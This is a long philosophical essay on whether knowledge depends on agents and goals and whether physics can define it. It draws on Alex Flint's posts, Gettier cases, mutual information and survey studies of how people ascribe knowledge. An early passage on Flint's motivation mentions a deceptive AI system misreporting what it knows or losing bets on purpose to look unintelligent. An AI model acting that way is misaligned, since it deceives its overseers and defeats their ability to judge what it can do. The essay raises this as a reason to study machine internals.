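# Does the concept of knowledge depend on agency, and can physics describe it?

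## What does it mean to ask for a physical definition of knowledge?

A physical definition of knowledge would state, in terms of matter and how it changes, when one part of the world holds knowledge about another. Philosophers have mostly started with a subject, usually a person, and asked what must be true for that subject to know something. The basic ingredients of physics are states, regions of space, and laws that carry one state into the next. Subjects are not among them, so it is not obvious that anyone could define knowledge in these terms without first assuming a knower.

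Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build capable machines that use their abilities for good), turned this question into a challenge in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). Flint imagines a closed shipping container in which animals, plants and computers move about. Someone points to a region inside and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. The challenge is to say what this claim means at the level of physics and how anyone could test it.

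He poses the same challenge for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule determines every cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Someone makes the same claim about a patch of the grid. The tester isn't told how the supposed knowledge is encoded, where an agent might end and its surroundings begin, or how any computation in the grid works. The grid makes a good test because she can see every cell, knows all of the grid's "physics", and can run it forward as often as she likes. If she still cannot judge the claim, she lacks a definition of knowledge rather than data.

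Flint asked for a physical definition of knowledge because a theory of knowledge might help people recognise dangerous machines before deploying them. His working hypothesis is that an entity needs knowledge of its environment before it can have power over it. Developers obtain machine-learning systems by large automated searches, and they understand rather little of how the resulting systems work inside. Flint would be only mildly concerned, for example, to find that a robot vacuum cleaner had recorded videos of people. He might switch it off if he found that it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, even though the videos may contain all the data needed to build that understanding. Questioning the machine doesn't help in the cases that worry him most, since a deceptive system could misreport what it knows, or even lose bets on purpose to look unintelligent. He therefore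 wanted a definition that people could apply to a machine's internals.

For this purpose, Flint uses "knowledge" to mean something both informative and ready for action, and he admits that this may stretch standard use. On his account, natural selection accumulates knowledge in the genome, though hardly anyone would say a genome has beliefs. A complete video archive counts as low in knowledge, even though a patient viewer could learn many facts from it.

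### The doubt about agents, and the claims inside it

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) followed the challenge with four attempted definitions and a literature review, but none of the definitions satisfied him. A reader who writes as Jemist commented on an early post in the series, suggesting that the human concept of knowledge may be bundled with so many notions of agents and optimizers that it is hard to describe at the level of physics in a way humans would find comfortable. An agent here is a system that directs its behaviour at outcomes and adjusts to circumstances to reach them. An optimizing system is, more broadly, one that moves from many starting configurations to a small set of target configurations despite disturbances. Jemist was tentative and allowed that later posts might prove the suggestion wrong. Flint accepted that his "knowledge" was not quite what philosophers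 or cognitive scientists mean by the word, and agreed that systems which accumulate knowledge look like a special case of optimizing systems.

A second reader, Chris Leong, did not expect goal-independent knowledge to have a nice definition, because how much a fact matters depends on what one is trying to do. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock arriving from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe that any intelligent species could decode.

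Jemist's remark contains several claims that can come apart:

- The *conceptual claim*: the ordinary concept of knowledge depends on notions of goals, agents or use.
- The *definability claim*: people can define knowledge at the level of physics, either directly or through physical definitions of goals and agents.
- The *intelligibility claim*: such a definition would be short and clear enough for people to understand and apply.

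Jemist leans towards the conceptual claim and doubts the intelligibility claim. On definability the comment is close to neutral.

Even if knowledge involves goals and physics has no goals in it, it doesn't follow that physics has no room for knowledge, because goals might themselves be definable in physical terms. The concept of a widow depends on the concept of marriage, but we can still define "widow" if we also define marriage or take it for granted. Similarly, suppose that to know about something is to hold information about it in a form ready to serve a goal. If somebody then produces a physical definition of a goal, we can substitute it for the word "goal", and the definition of knowledge will mention only physical things. The conceptual claim and the definability claim would then both be true.

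The substitution would still fail if goals had no physical definition, or if the only workable definition of goals relied on knowledge, which would make the two definitions circular. Flint runs some risk of this circularity because he hoped, in part, to use knowledge to explain agency. A ball rolling down a hill, a computer calculating the square root of two by successive improvement, and a team of people building a house all converge on a small set of end states. Flint observes that only the builders accumulate knowledge along the way, and wonders whether this is the central difference between agents and other optimizing systems. If we define agents as optimizing systems that accumulate knowledge, we can't also define knowledge as what agents accumulate.

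A concept can also be definable in physical terms without the definition being intelligible. A Game of Life board of 100 by 100 cells has 2^10,000 possible configurations, a finite number with more than 3,000 digits. If everything relevant to knowledge is on the board, someone with unlimited time could define the accumulation of knowledge in a given patch by listing every starting configuration from which it happens. The list would be correct but nearly useless, because its writer would already need to be able to recognise knowledge, and a reader would learn nothing from it about a larger board.

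### The philosophers' analysis

Philosophers who analyse knowledge usually mean propositional knowledge, which is knowing *that* something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the traditional definition of this as justified true belief, meaning that a subject S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The truth condition excludes confident mistakes, since nobody can know that eighty-four is prime. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, such as when a man is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails and it does.

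In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a belief can satisfy the formula and still be true only by luck. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones owns no Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and his evidence justifies it, yet he doesn't seem to know it. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs, but no analysis has won wide acceptance.

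A state inside Smith's head agrees with the state of the world, but that isn't enough for knowledge, so a physical definition must also require that the agreement come about in the right way. Some repairs try to specify the right way in terms a physicist could begin to work with. One requires that the fact itself caused the belief, and another that the belief came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Simple versions of both face further counterexamples of the same kind.

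Flint read some of this literature, mainly through an encyclopedia article, and was disappointed that it focuses on what people mean by the words "know" and "believe". His main objection was that it takes subjects with beliefs as given, which he suspected brings in an unnoticed model of the agent. His own series starts from a mechanistic universe instead, though he did not claim that this is better in every way. His complaint is fair about the form of the analyses, since even the causal and reliability theories begin with "S believes that P". It is less fair about their aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analysts who want the structure of the concept from those who want to know what knowledge consists of, as a chemist wants to know the composition of a sample. Flint wants the second kind of answer, and so do some philosophers.

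### Measuring information

Flint's attempts, and most of the other physical proposals, borrow from information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values X can take. A fair coin has two values with probability ½ each, which gives exactly 1 bit, the uncertainty that a single yes-or-no question removes. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

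The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that one loses, on average, by learning Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the pair. Suppose a coin lies in a closed box with a camera that sets a memory cell to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin and the cell each have 1 bit of entropy. The pair also has only 1 bit, because heads always goes with 1 and tails with 0, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the camera is disconnected and a second coin toss sets the cell instead, the pair has four equally likely combinations, or 2 bits, and the mutual information falls to 0. With a connected camera that is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

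Mutual information is defined over a range of possible cases, not for a single case. Bertrand Russell, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, described a person who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right and so gains a true belief without knowledge. The clock's hands stay in the same place whatever the hour, so their mutual information with the time is sensibly 0 bits, even when the clock is right. But the need for a range of cases also creates a difficulty, because calculating mutual information requires probabilities for the different ways the system might have been, and a single closed container does not come with a list of alternatives.

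A real coin contains roughly 10²² atoms, and "heads" covers an immense number of atomic arrangements. Grouping many detailed physical states into fewer high-level states is called coarse-graining. Different groupings can give different answers about the same box. Suppose the box holds two fair coins and the memory cell records only whether they match. The cell has 0 bits of mutual information with the coins if we group their states by the face of the first coin, but 1 bit if we group them by match or mismatch. Anyone who defines knowledge as mutual information between high-level states therefore has to explain which groupings count, and why. Flint tried allowing only groupings in which each high-level state is enough to predict the next without the underlying details, as with the zeros and ones in a computer.

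### What kind of definition could it be?

The simplest kind of physical definition is an identity, such as that between water and H₂O, where everything that is one is also the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts this with memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees, and which silicon chips might one day supply. Knowledge looks much more like memory than like water. The shape of a coastline can be recorded in ink on parchment, in charges on a chip and in the connections of a navigator's brain, which have no single substance or structure in common.

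A functional definition deals with this by stating what a thing does and leaving open what it is made of. Mousetraps and valve lifters are standard examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that the physical counterpart of such a kind would be a disjunction of all its possible realisations ("this arrangement, or that one, or that other one"), which is very unlikely to be a kind in any physical science. His argument bears mostly on intelligibility, since a disjunction of that sort is a list like the clerk's.

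But a single definition can cover many materials without being a list. Temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, something slightly different in a solid, and something else again in a plasma, yet it is a textbook case of successful reduction. Physicists have one short, purely physical formula that covers all these cases. It defines temperature by how a system's entropy changes with its energy, whatever the system is made of. Flint would need something comparable for knowledge.

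The word "function" can refer to a causal role or a purpose. In the philosophy of mind, a functional definition usually identifies a state by its causes and effects, which physics routinely describes. But a mousetrap's function is its purpose, catching mice, and it is still a mousetrap if it sits in a drawer and never catches one. Knowledge may not need goals if it is functional only in the causal sense, but if it is functional in the way a mousetrap is, a physical definition of knowledge also has to explain in physical terms what a purpose is.

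Many people would accept that knowledge supervenes on physical properties, which is a weaker relation than definition, even if they thought no definition was possible. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas. Being painted by El Greco does not, because it also depends on the history of the canvas.

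Knowledge supervenes on the physical if there can be no difference in knowledge without some physical difference somewhere. Reduction requires supervenience, but supervenience does not obviously guarantee reduction. Leuenberger's (2018) *Global Supervenience without Reducibility* examines whether the supervenience of one class of properties on another, across entire possible worlds, guarantees that the first can be defined in terms of the second. Standard versions of non-reductive physicalism, a widely held position in the philosophy of mind, presuppose that it does not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* also records an old worry that supervenience may only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determination itself. Believing that knowledge supervenes on physics does not by itself help with Flint's container.

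Knowledge seems to resemble the forged painting's authorship more than its colour. The book chapter *Changes* points out that the Gettier literature contains many cases in which people have the same inputs and the same true beliefs based on them, but different knowledge. So two regions could be alike atom for atom while only one of them holds knowledge, because their surroundings or histories differ. A tester would then need to examine more than the region Flint's claimant points to. Flint's approach allows for this, since he looked for a correspondence between the configuration of the region and that of the whole system.

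### What the definition has to achieve

Flint wants a definition that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge. Under this definition, every entity that exerts goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge. The definition should apply to a spatial region without presupposing any particular structure inside or outside it. It may contain sub-definitions of "agent" or "computer", but should not use either as a basic ingredient. Flint explicitly does not ask for a practical way to detect or limit knowledge, so a definition could meet his standards even if nobody could ever compute it for a real robot.

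Because sub-definitions are allowed, Jemist's doubt need not end Flint's project. Flint could accept that knowledge is unintelligible apart from agents and still continue, provided that he first defined agents in physical terms.

The demand about goal-directed influence rules out only definitions that are too narrow, since a definition on which everything accumulates knowledge would meet it. It also assumes Flint's hypothesis that power requires knowledge, so a powerful entity without knowledge would count against the definition rather than the hypothesis. And checking whether a definition meets the demand requires an independent way of recognising goal-directed influence. Flint (2021) acknowledges this in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, where he calls effective goal-directed action the informal goalpost to which he had compared each earlier definition. He therefore uses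 goals to test a definition even when he keeps them out of the definition itself.

The philosophy of knowledge and of representation suggests some requirements that are not on Flint's list. The most familiar is truth, which mutual information does not guarantee. If we wire the memory cell backwards, so that heads gives 0 and tails gives 1, it still shares exactly 1 bit with the coin. Mutual information alone does not determine whether the cell is wrong about the coin or right in a reversed code.

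A physical definition of knowledge should also allow for error. Knowledge cannot be false, but a system capable of knowledge should also be capable of getting things wrong. Suppose a jammed fuel gauge reads "half full" when the tank is empty. If a state is always about whatever produced it, the reading is an accurate report about the grit in the gauge rather than a mistake about the fuel. Under such a definition, we could not distinguish a mistake from an accurate report about something else.

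Another addition is that the definition should not depend on the format in which knowledge is stored, though Flint comes close to this. His Game of Life tester receives no information about the encoding. He also gave up his first definition, which relied on a visible resemblance between map and territory, because a map of a coastline stored in computer memory need not look like the coastline.

The last added requirement is that no arbitrary choice should determine the answer. The two coins example showed that a choice of grouping can do so, and so can choices of probabilities, boundaries and codes. If any code were allowed, one could pair each possible state of a brick with a possible arrangement of ships in the Atlantic and then "read" the fleet's positions from the brick, even though all the information about the ships would be in the codebook. This requirement is in tension with the previous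 one, because a definition has to allow many codes but not all of them.

A handful of cases, most of them Flint's, serve to test the proposals:

- A rock in orbit, on which photons from the Earth leave minute traces of human affairs.
- The case of a computer that is searching for an object, where the same light falls on the casing as on the camera.
- A data recorder that stores everything its sensors deliver and makes no model of it.
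- A textbook, which sets out in usable form what a reader could otherwise extract from raw data only with great labour.
- An accurate map of a coastline aboard a ship that sinks before anyone uses it.

Flint judges that the rock and the casing have no meaningful knowledge, that the recorder has some but less than a system with a model, and that the textbook and the map do contain knowledge. These are ordinary judgements, but not all his readers shared them. One reader, duck_master, was willing to say that the rock, considered as a quantum object, has knowledge of human affairs because the information is stored in it. Another, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on that view. Flint replied to duck_master that one may well be able to extract such facts from a rock, but that he was looking for information that a system can act on.

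## Does everyday talk of knowledge depend on goals and action?

People mostly talk about knowledge in practical situations. They ask who knows the way to the station, or complain that the plumber should have known about the second valve. This gives some immediate appeal to Jemist's suggestion that the concept is inseparable from agents. But a word can be useful to people with goals without having goals in its meaning. Travellers use the word "north" to find their way, yet we can define north by the axis on which the Earth turns, without mentioning travellers. A weed, by contrast, is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so even an expert botanist could not pick out the weeds in a field without considering what gardeners want.

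If "knowledge" works like "north", the conceptual claim is true only in the weak sense that goals explain why we have the word. Knowledge could still be defined without mentioning goals. If the word works like "weed", anyone who defines knowledge in physical terms must define goals too. Philosophers who connect knowledge with action disagree about which of these comparisons is right, though they don't always put the question this way.

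### Good informants

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig asked what people need the concept of knowledge for before he asked what it means. He imagined a simple community that lacks the concept. Its members need true beliefs about their surroundings but can't see or hear enough themselves, so they have to rely on each other. Suppose a woman who can't see the river wants to find out whether it is low enough to cross. She can't check the answers she gets, so she needs some way to recognise people who are likely to be right about it. Craig hypothesised that the concept of knowledge serves to flag such people, whom he called good informants.

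At first the label would suit only the person asking. She wants somebody nearby who is willing to talk and reliable enough for her crossing. But people also recommend informants to others, whose purposes they may not know, and they collect answers for later use. So they come to want a label that doesn't depend on who is asking or why. Craig calls this change objectivisation. It explains how a spy who will never talk can still know the secret, although he is useless as an informant.

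Craig also distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but nobody says that the tree knows how old it is. The same is true of Flint's rock, with its traces of light from the Earth, and of his data recorder. A textbook is harder to place, because we say that it contains knowledge but not that it knows anything.

Michael Hannon defends a later version of the idea in *What's the Point of Knowledge?* (2019). Every language seems to have a word for knowing, and Hannon takes this as a sign that the concept meets a need all humans share. He follows Craig in thinking that this is the need to pick out reliable informants.

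Craig and Hannon explain why we have a word for knowledge. In Craig's account, the concept becomes more widely useful as it depends less on the questioner's particular goals, which is roughly the history one would expect for a word like "north". Goals may still affect how reliable an informant must be to count as knowing. Facts about the informant don't settle this, and a community would presumably choose the threshold by what its members usually need. Craig also thought necessary and sufficient conditions were unsuitable for describing the concept, which conflicts with Flint's aim of finding them.

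### Skill and guidance

Ernest Sosa treats knowledge as a kind of success. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) he compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target *because of* the skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back onto the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa says that knowledge, in its basic form, is apt belief, or belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Smith's lucky belief about Jones and Barcelona is like the shot that the wind blew off course and back.

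Sosa makes an aim part of what knowledge is, because a belief, like a shot, can succeed or fail only relative to an aim. The believer needs no practical plans. A belief aims at truth whatever else the believer wants, and Sosa allows that it may do so with no more conscious intention than a heartbeat has. But something has to make truth the aim, and nothing in the memory cell that records a coin toss makes its state correct or incorrect. The person who built the device may have intended the cell to match the coin, and theories that ground content in natural selection are attempts to explain such an aim without a builder.

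John Hyman, in *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), treats knowledge as the ability to be guided by facts. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining. If she knows that it is raining, that fact can be her reason. If she mistook another city's forecast for her own and happens to be right, she acts on her belief, but the fact that it is raining doesn't guide her. Facts can guide what someone thinks or feels as well as what she does, so a paralysed patient who is relieved that an operation went well can know that it did.

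Hyman thus defines knowledge partly in terms of agents, or at least beings who do and feel things for reasons, but he doesn't tie it to any particular goal. Someone who wants to stay dry and someone who enjoys getting wet can use the same ability, and a person keeps it when she isn't using it. This is close to what Flint means by information ready for action. A physicist who adopted Hyman's account would have to explain how being guided by a fact differs from merely responding to it. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but few people think it acts for reasons.

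### Bob and the bank

Jason Stanley goes further, as do Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. They hold that what a person stands to lose can help determine whether he knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. The usual illustration is a pair of stories about a bank. The version here is from *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, in which Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019) presented it to thousands of people.

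In both stories, Bob and his wife drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon, meaning to deposit some money, and see long queues inside. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife points out that lots of banks close on Saturdays. Bob replies that he knows the bank will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. The bank will in fact be open. In the low-stakes story, it doesn't much matter when they deposit the money. In the high-stakes story, they have written a large and important cheque, which the bank will refuse unless the money is in the account before Monday morning.

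To see why the cheque might matter to what Bob knows, let p be the probability, on his evidence, that the bank will be open on Saturday. Let c be the cost of queueing today and L the loss if they come back and find the bank closed. Driving home is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

Suppose that p is 0.95 and queuing causes Bob 1 unit of annoyance. If a closed bank would cause him 5 units, he needs p to be above 0.8, so he can sensibly drive home. If it would cause him 1,000 units, he needs p to be above 0.999, so he should join the queue. Fantl and McGrath add a principle, roughly that if you know something, you can rationally act as if it is true. Bob with the important cheque cannot rationally act as if the bank will be open. It follows that he doesn't know it will be, although his evidence is just as good and his belief just as true as in the low-stakes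 story.

On this view, what someone knows depends partly on what they have to lose, much as whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. Two men with the same memory of the same bank could differ in what they know because one of them has a larger cheque outstanding. A physical definition of knowledge would have to take account of what each man has to lose.

Contextualists such as Keith DeRose explain the stories differently. They think the standard for counting as "knowing" something varies with the conversation, much as a person must be taller to count as "tall" when people are talking about basketball players. Practical concerns would then help select a standard, but each standard could itself be defined without reference to goals.

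### Keeping goals out

René Descartes excused his extravagant doubts in the *Meditations* by saying he was "concentrating only on knowledge, not on action". Turri and Buckwalter's *Descartes's Schism, Locke's Reunion* traces the modern dispute to this remark and to John Locke's reply that the senses give us all the certainty we need to govern our actions. Descartes's successors, often called purists, hold that knowledge depends only on truth-related factors: whether the belief is true, whether the person really holds it, and how good the evidence is.

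Purists can respond to Bob's case in two ways. They can reject the principle that knowing something always entitles you to act on it. People do say "I know I locked the door, but I'll just check" without seeming to contradict themselves. Or purists can accept that Bob seems not to know in the high-stakes story, and explain this by the indirect effects of the stakes. The importance of the cheque may make Bob less sure, make us doubt that the bank will be open, or make his confidence look hasty.

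Some indirect explanations still involve goals. Brian Weatherson, for example, proposes a pragmatic notion of belief instead of changing our view of knowledge. If what Bob believes depends partly on what he is prepared to act on, the stakes are now part of the definition of belief instead of the definition of knowledge. A physicist who defined knowledge in terms of belief would still have to account for the stakes.

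In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that knowing is a basic mental state, which we cannot analyse into belief plus something else. He uses knowledge to explain other things, including action. In one of his examples, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house because he knows that there is a diamond in it. If he had only had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house, inferred from a false tip that one was under the bed, he would probably have given up after looking there. So knowledge can help explain action without being defined in terms of action. If Williamson is right, we won't find a physical definition of knowledge by analysing the concept, but we may still discover one empirically, as chemists did for water.

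Useless knowledge also seems to favour the purists. A man in a dentist's waiting room counts the ceiling tiles and finds that there are 212. He has no use for the number and forgets it by evening, but for an hour or so he knows it. Zagzebski writes in *What is Knowledge* that all parties agree that knowledge is a good state, at least in the sense of being desirable, but the tile count makes even that somewhat harder to accept.

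The example refutes the view that a piece of knowledge must serve a goal the knower actually has, but it is a weak objection to more careful accounts. Hyman requires only that the man could be guided by the number, perhaps in a bet with the receptionist. Stanley, Fantl and McGrath can say that knowledge is easier to have when nothing depends on it. Flint's accurate map aboard a sinking ship is similar, because nobody will ever use it but somebody could have.

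### Do people care about the stakes?

Philosophers on both sides of the bank dispute have appealed to what ordinary speakers would say, which researchers can check. Rose and colleagues gave one of Bob's two stories to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries, in 14 languages. They asked whether the deposit was important in the story, and excluded the 22% who answered wrongly. Of the remaining 3,530, more than 80% said that Bob's statement "I know the bank will be open" was true. The stakes made a statistically significant difference at only three sites (Spain, the UK and Japan), and the difference was small at each.

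People sometimes take a character's point of view when they say what he knows. The sentence "everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" sounds acceptable even though stress turned out not to cause them. Rose and colleagues therefore also asked whether Bob knows, or only thinks he knows. On this stricter question, 63% chose "knows" when the stakes were low and 58% when they were high. The difference is in the direction Stanley would predict, but five percentage points is much smaller than the switch between knowledge and ignorance that many philosophers had expected.

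However, the experimenters never asked participants whether Bob *should* drive home. Someone who thinks it would be fine for him to come back on Saturday, even with the cheque outstanding, can accept Fantl and McGrath's principle and still say that Bob knows. The result is good evidence that stakes alone hardly affect people's judgements, but it doesn't test the connection between knowledge and sensible action.

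Some earlier experiments did seem to find an effect of stakes. Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student has to proofread his paper before he knows that it contains no typos. The median answer was 2 when little depended on the paper and 5 when a lot did. But Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found that the effect persists when "knows" is replaced by "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". The stakes seem to affect how much proofreading people think the student *has to* do, whichever of these verbs the question uses.

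Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, compared the two kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries, including previously untested indigenous groups. One kind fixes the evidence and asks whether the person knows, as in Bob's story. The other asks how much evidence the person would need to know, as in the proofreading story. They found no effect of stakes with the first kind, which supports Rose and colleagues' result, but did find one with the second. They think people's beliefs about when it is appropriate to ascribe knowledge differ from how they actually ascribe it. If so, researchers can't simply infer the concept of knowledge from survey answers, because the two kinds of question support different conclusions about whether stakes matter.

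*Are knowledge ascriptions sensitive to social context* attributes the mixed results to "psychological distance", meaning that people evaluate a scenario differently depending on how remote from it they feel. Even a real effect of stakes wouldn't settle the philosophical question, because, as *Are folks purists or pragmatic encroachers* points out, it is hard to tell whether pragmatic encroachment best explains the effects researchers have found.

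### Does "should" come before "knows"?

Judgements about knowledge are much more closely tied to judgements about what someone should do than to stakes. Turri and Buckwalter gave each of 602 people in the United States one of forty versions of a story about Jennifer, an intelligence analyst compiling a file on a foreign operative called Ivan. Depending on the version, she gets her information from a hunch, an inference, a source, her memory or her own eyes, and it concerns something trivial, such as whether Ivan is left-handed, or serious, such as whether he bought a nuclear weapon. Participants rated their agreement with several statements, including that Jennifer knows the information and that she should write it in the file.

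On their own, participants' ratings of what Jennifer should do accounted for about 36% of the variation in their ratings of what she knows. In a second experiment, with 302 people and a story about a barista updating a menu, the figure was 44%. Judgements about truth and evidence explained part of this connection, but most of it remained in the first experiment and somewhat more than half in the second. Stakes had no direct effect in either experiment.

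People may think someone should act on a claim because she knows it is true, or they may say she knows it because they think she should act on it. Turri, Buckwalter and Rose tried to find out which in *Actionability Judgments Cause Knowledge Judgments*. They told 200 people a story in which a source told Jennifer that Ivan had given up either his low-carb diet or selling arms to terrorists. In the arms version, her report was final and she would answer for the consequences. On a seven-point scale, agreement that she should write the information in her report fell from 5.20 in the diet version to 3.60 in the arms version, and agreement that she knows it fell from 4.53 to 3.49.

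The researchers then used an algorithm to search for the causal model that best fitted the correlations. In that model, judgements about what Jennifer should do caused judgements about what she knows. A model with the causation reversed fitted badly. The direction of causation was the same in a second experiment, with 205 people and another story about a coffee menu.

The evidence is interesting, but the causal claim is less secure than the paper's title suggests. The researchers randomised only the stakes. Each participant gave both judgements on the same screen, and the algorithm inferred from the pattern of answers which came first. This inference also relies on the assumption that no unmeasured factor causes both judgements, as Turri and colleagues acknowledge.

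The second experiment raises a further doubt about whether "should" judgements cause "knows" judgements. Higher stakes increased agreement that Christina, who updates the menu, should list the information, from 6.00 to 6.56, but agreement that she knows it barely changed, from 6.13 to 6.19. If "should" judgements cause "knows" judgements, one would expect at least some of the increase to carry over. The result fits at least as well with the reverse explanation, that people decide what Christina should do by considering both what she knows and how much is at stake. Turri and colleagues report rejecting a different alternative, in which stakes affected "should" judgements only by first affecting "knows" judgements.

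The order may also vary with the task. In a model by Turri, judgements about what someone knows came first. They influenced judgements about what she sees, which in turn influenced judgements about what she may assert.

Values can affect knowledge judgements in a different way. In *The epistemic side-effect effect*, Beebe and Buckwalter found that people are more likely to say that someone knows an action will have a certain side effect when the side effect is bad than when it is good. This is hard for a purist to explain, because whether an outcome is good has no obvious bearing on how well anyone can foresee it. They call their findings preliminary, however.

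### How closely should a definition follow ordinary use?

A more recent experiment raises the question of how far to trust ordinary use. Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, in *Justified True Belief revisited*, asked 1,295 American adults whether a man called Steve knows certain claims about astrophysics and climate change. They independently varied whether the claim was true, whether Steve was confident of it, and what grounds he had for it. Confidence mattered most. Making Steve uncertain reduced the chance that people credited him with knowledge by 42 percentage points, while making the claim false reduced it by 18. The quality of his grounds made little difference. When Steve was confident of a false claim, about half the participants still said he knew it.

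Taken at face value, these results are as bad for purists as for their opponents, since purists explain knowledge in terms of truth and evidence. But Fischer and colleagues didn't offer participants the choice between "knows" and "thinks he knows" that Rose and colleagues used, so some may have been describing how things looked to Steve. Either way, a physical definition that copied these answers would count confident errors as knowledge. Anyone defining knowledge has good reason to follow ordinary use in some respects and correct it in others.

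### Apes, children and machines

Phillips and colleagues (2020) argued in *Knowledge before belief* that the ability to represent what others know is more basic than the ability to represent what they believe. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), summarising the evidence, report that children keep track of who has had access to an event, and so knows about it, before they keep track of false beliefs. In the standard test of false belief, a character puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and someone else moves it. Three-year-olds typically expect the character to look for the chocolate in its new place. Many studies have found that great apes keep track of what others can see and what information they have had, but Rakoczy and Proft find no convincing evidence that apes keep track of beliefs.

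Antilici's *Knowledge First* reports that Williamson had already used this kind of finding in a footnote. He observed that if the concept of belief were a component of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first, but they seem to acquire the concept of knowledge first. Bender and Gatewood's *Knowledge is belief* still defends the older view that knowledge is a kind of belief, and adds that culture shapes it.

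A chimpanzee competing for food has a practical reason to track what a rival has seen, because this helps it predict what the rival will do. But it may track only whether the rival had a clear view of the food, which physics can describe in terms of eyes, light and obstacles. Here too, goals may explain why an animal has a concept without being part of the concept. The findings also suggest that tracking knowledge is older than asking for directions, so the need for good informants can't fully explain where the ability came from.

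People also ascribe knowledge to machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people attributed mental states to robots about as readily as to other kinds of agent, and were unwilling to say that a robot "knew" something only in a metaphorical sense when given that option. This doesn't show that they think robots really have minds. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, discusses the long-standing view that people can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that it really has one. The usual illustration is Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's film of moving geometric shapes, which viewers readily describe as chasing or hiding from one another. Thellman (2026) also distinguishes interpreting behaviour in mental terms from assuming that those terms correspond to something real inside the machine.

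How a machine is presented can also affect which mental capacities people attribute to it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which 470 people watched a video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video affected which capacities people attributed to the models.

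We can't tell from these studies whether people credit machines with knowledge because the machines hold information or because they use it. A more useful experiment would test how the public responds to Flint's data recorder example. It would describe two machines with identical records, only one of which can act on them, and ask people which machine knows what the records contain.

### What survives of the conceptual claim

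Ordinary speakers hardly adjust their use of "know" to what the knower stands to lose, unlike their use of "weed", which depends on what the gardener wants. A physical definition of the everyday concept can therefore probably leave out the stakes. Leaving out action altogether is harder to justify, because people's judgements about what someone knows are closely correlated with their judgements about what she should do, and neither truth nor evidence fully accounts for the correlation.

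Hyman would expect this, because on his account knowing a fact makes a person able to be guided by it. But Williamson would expect it too, since people might first judge what someone knows and then use that to decide what she should do. Only Hyman's explanation defines knowledge in terms of agents, and the experiments so far can't show which explanation is correct. Jemist's remark is therefore well supported as a claim about why people care who knows what, but much less so as a claim about what knowledge is. Someone can reasonably try to define knowledge without goals, but they have to explain why knowledge is so useful for acting if its definition doesn't mention action.

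## Is knowledge a correlation between a thing and its surroundings?

Anyone who hopes to define knowledge without mentioning goals will probably start with the idea that one thing can match another, as a good map matches the coast or a good memory matches what happened. Flint devoted three posts in his series to increasingly careful versions of this idea.

In the simplest version, knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings. Flint describes a test in which we convert a street map and a picture of the same area to greyscale, then plot the brightness of each point on the map against that of the same point in the picture. If the plot shows a pattern, each image helps to predict the other. The same method works for figurines on a military planning table, whose positions we can plot against the coordinates of real towns.

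The method fails for a map in a compressed computer file. A program could turn the file back into a picture that resembles the coast, but the file itself does not resemble it. Resemblance can also occur without knowledge. Two leaves from the same tree look alike, but neither contains knowledge about the other.

### The object in the eight bays

The compressed file still depends on the coast, because a different coast would have produced a different file. Mutual information measures this dependence regardless of the file's format. Flint therefore proposed running the container many times from different starting arrangements and measuring how much the state of the region reveals about the state of everything else.

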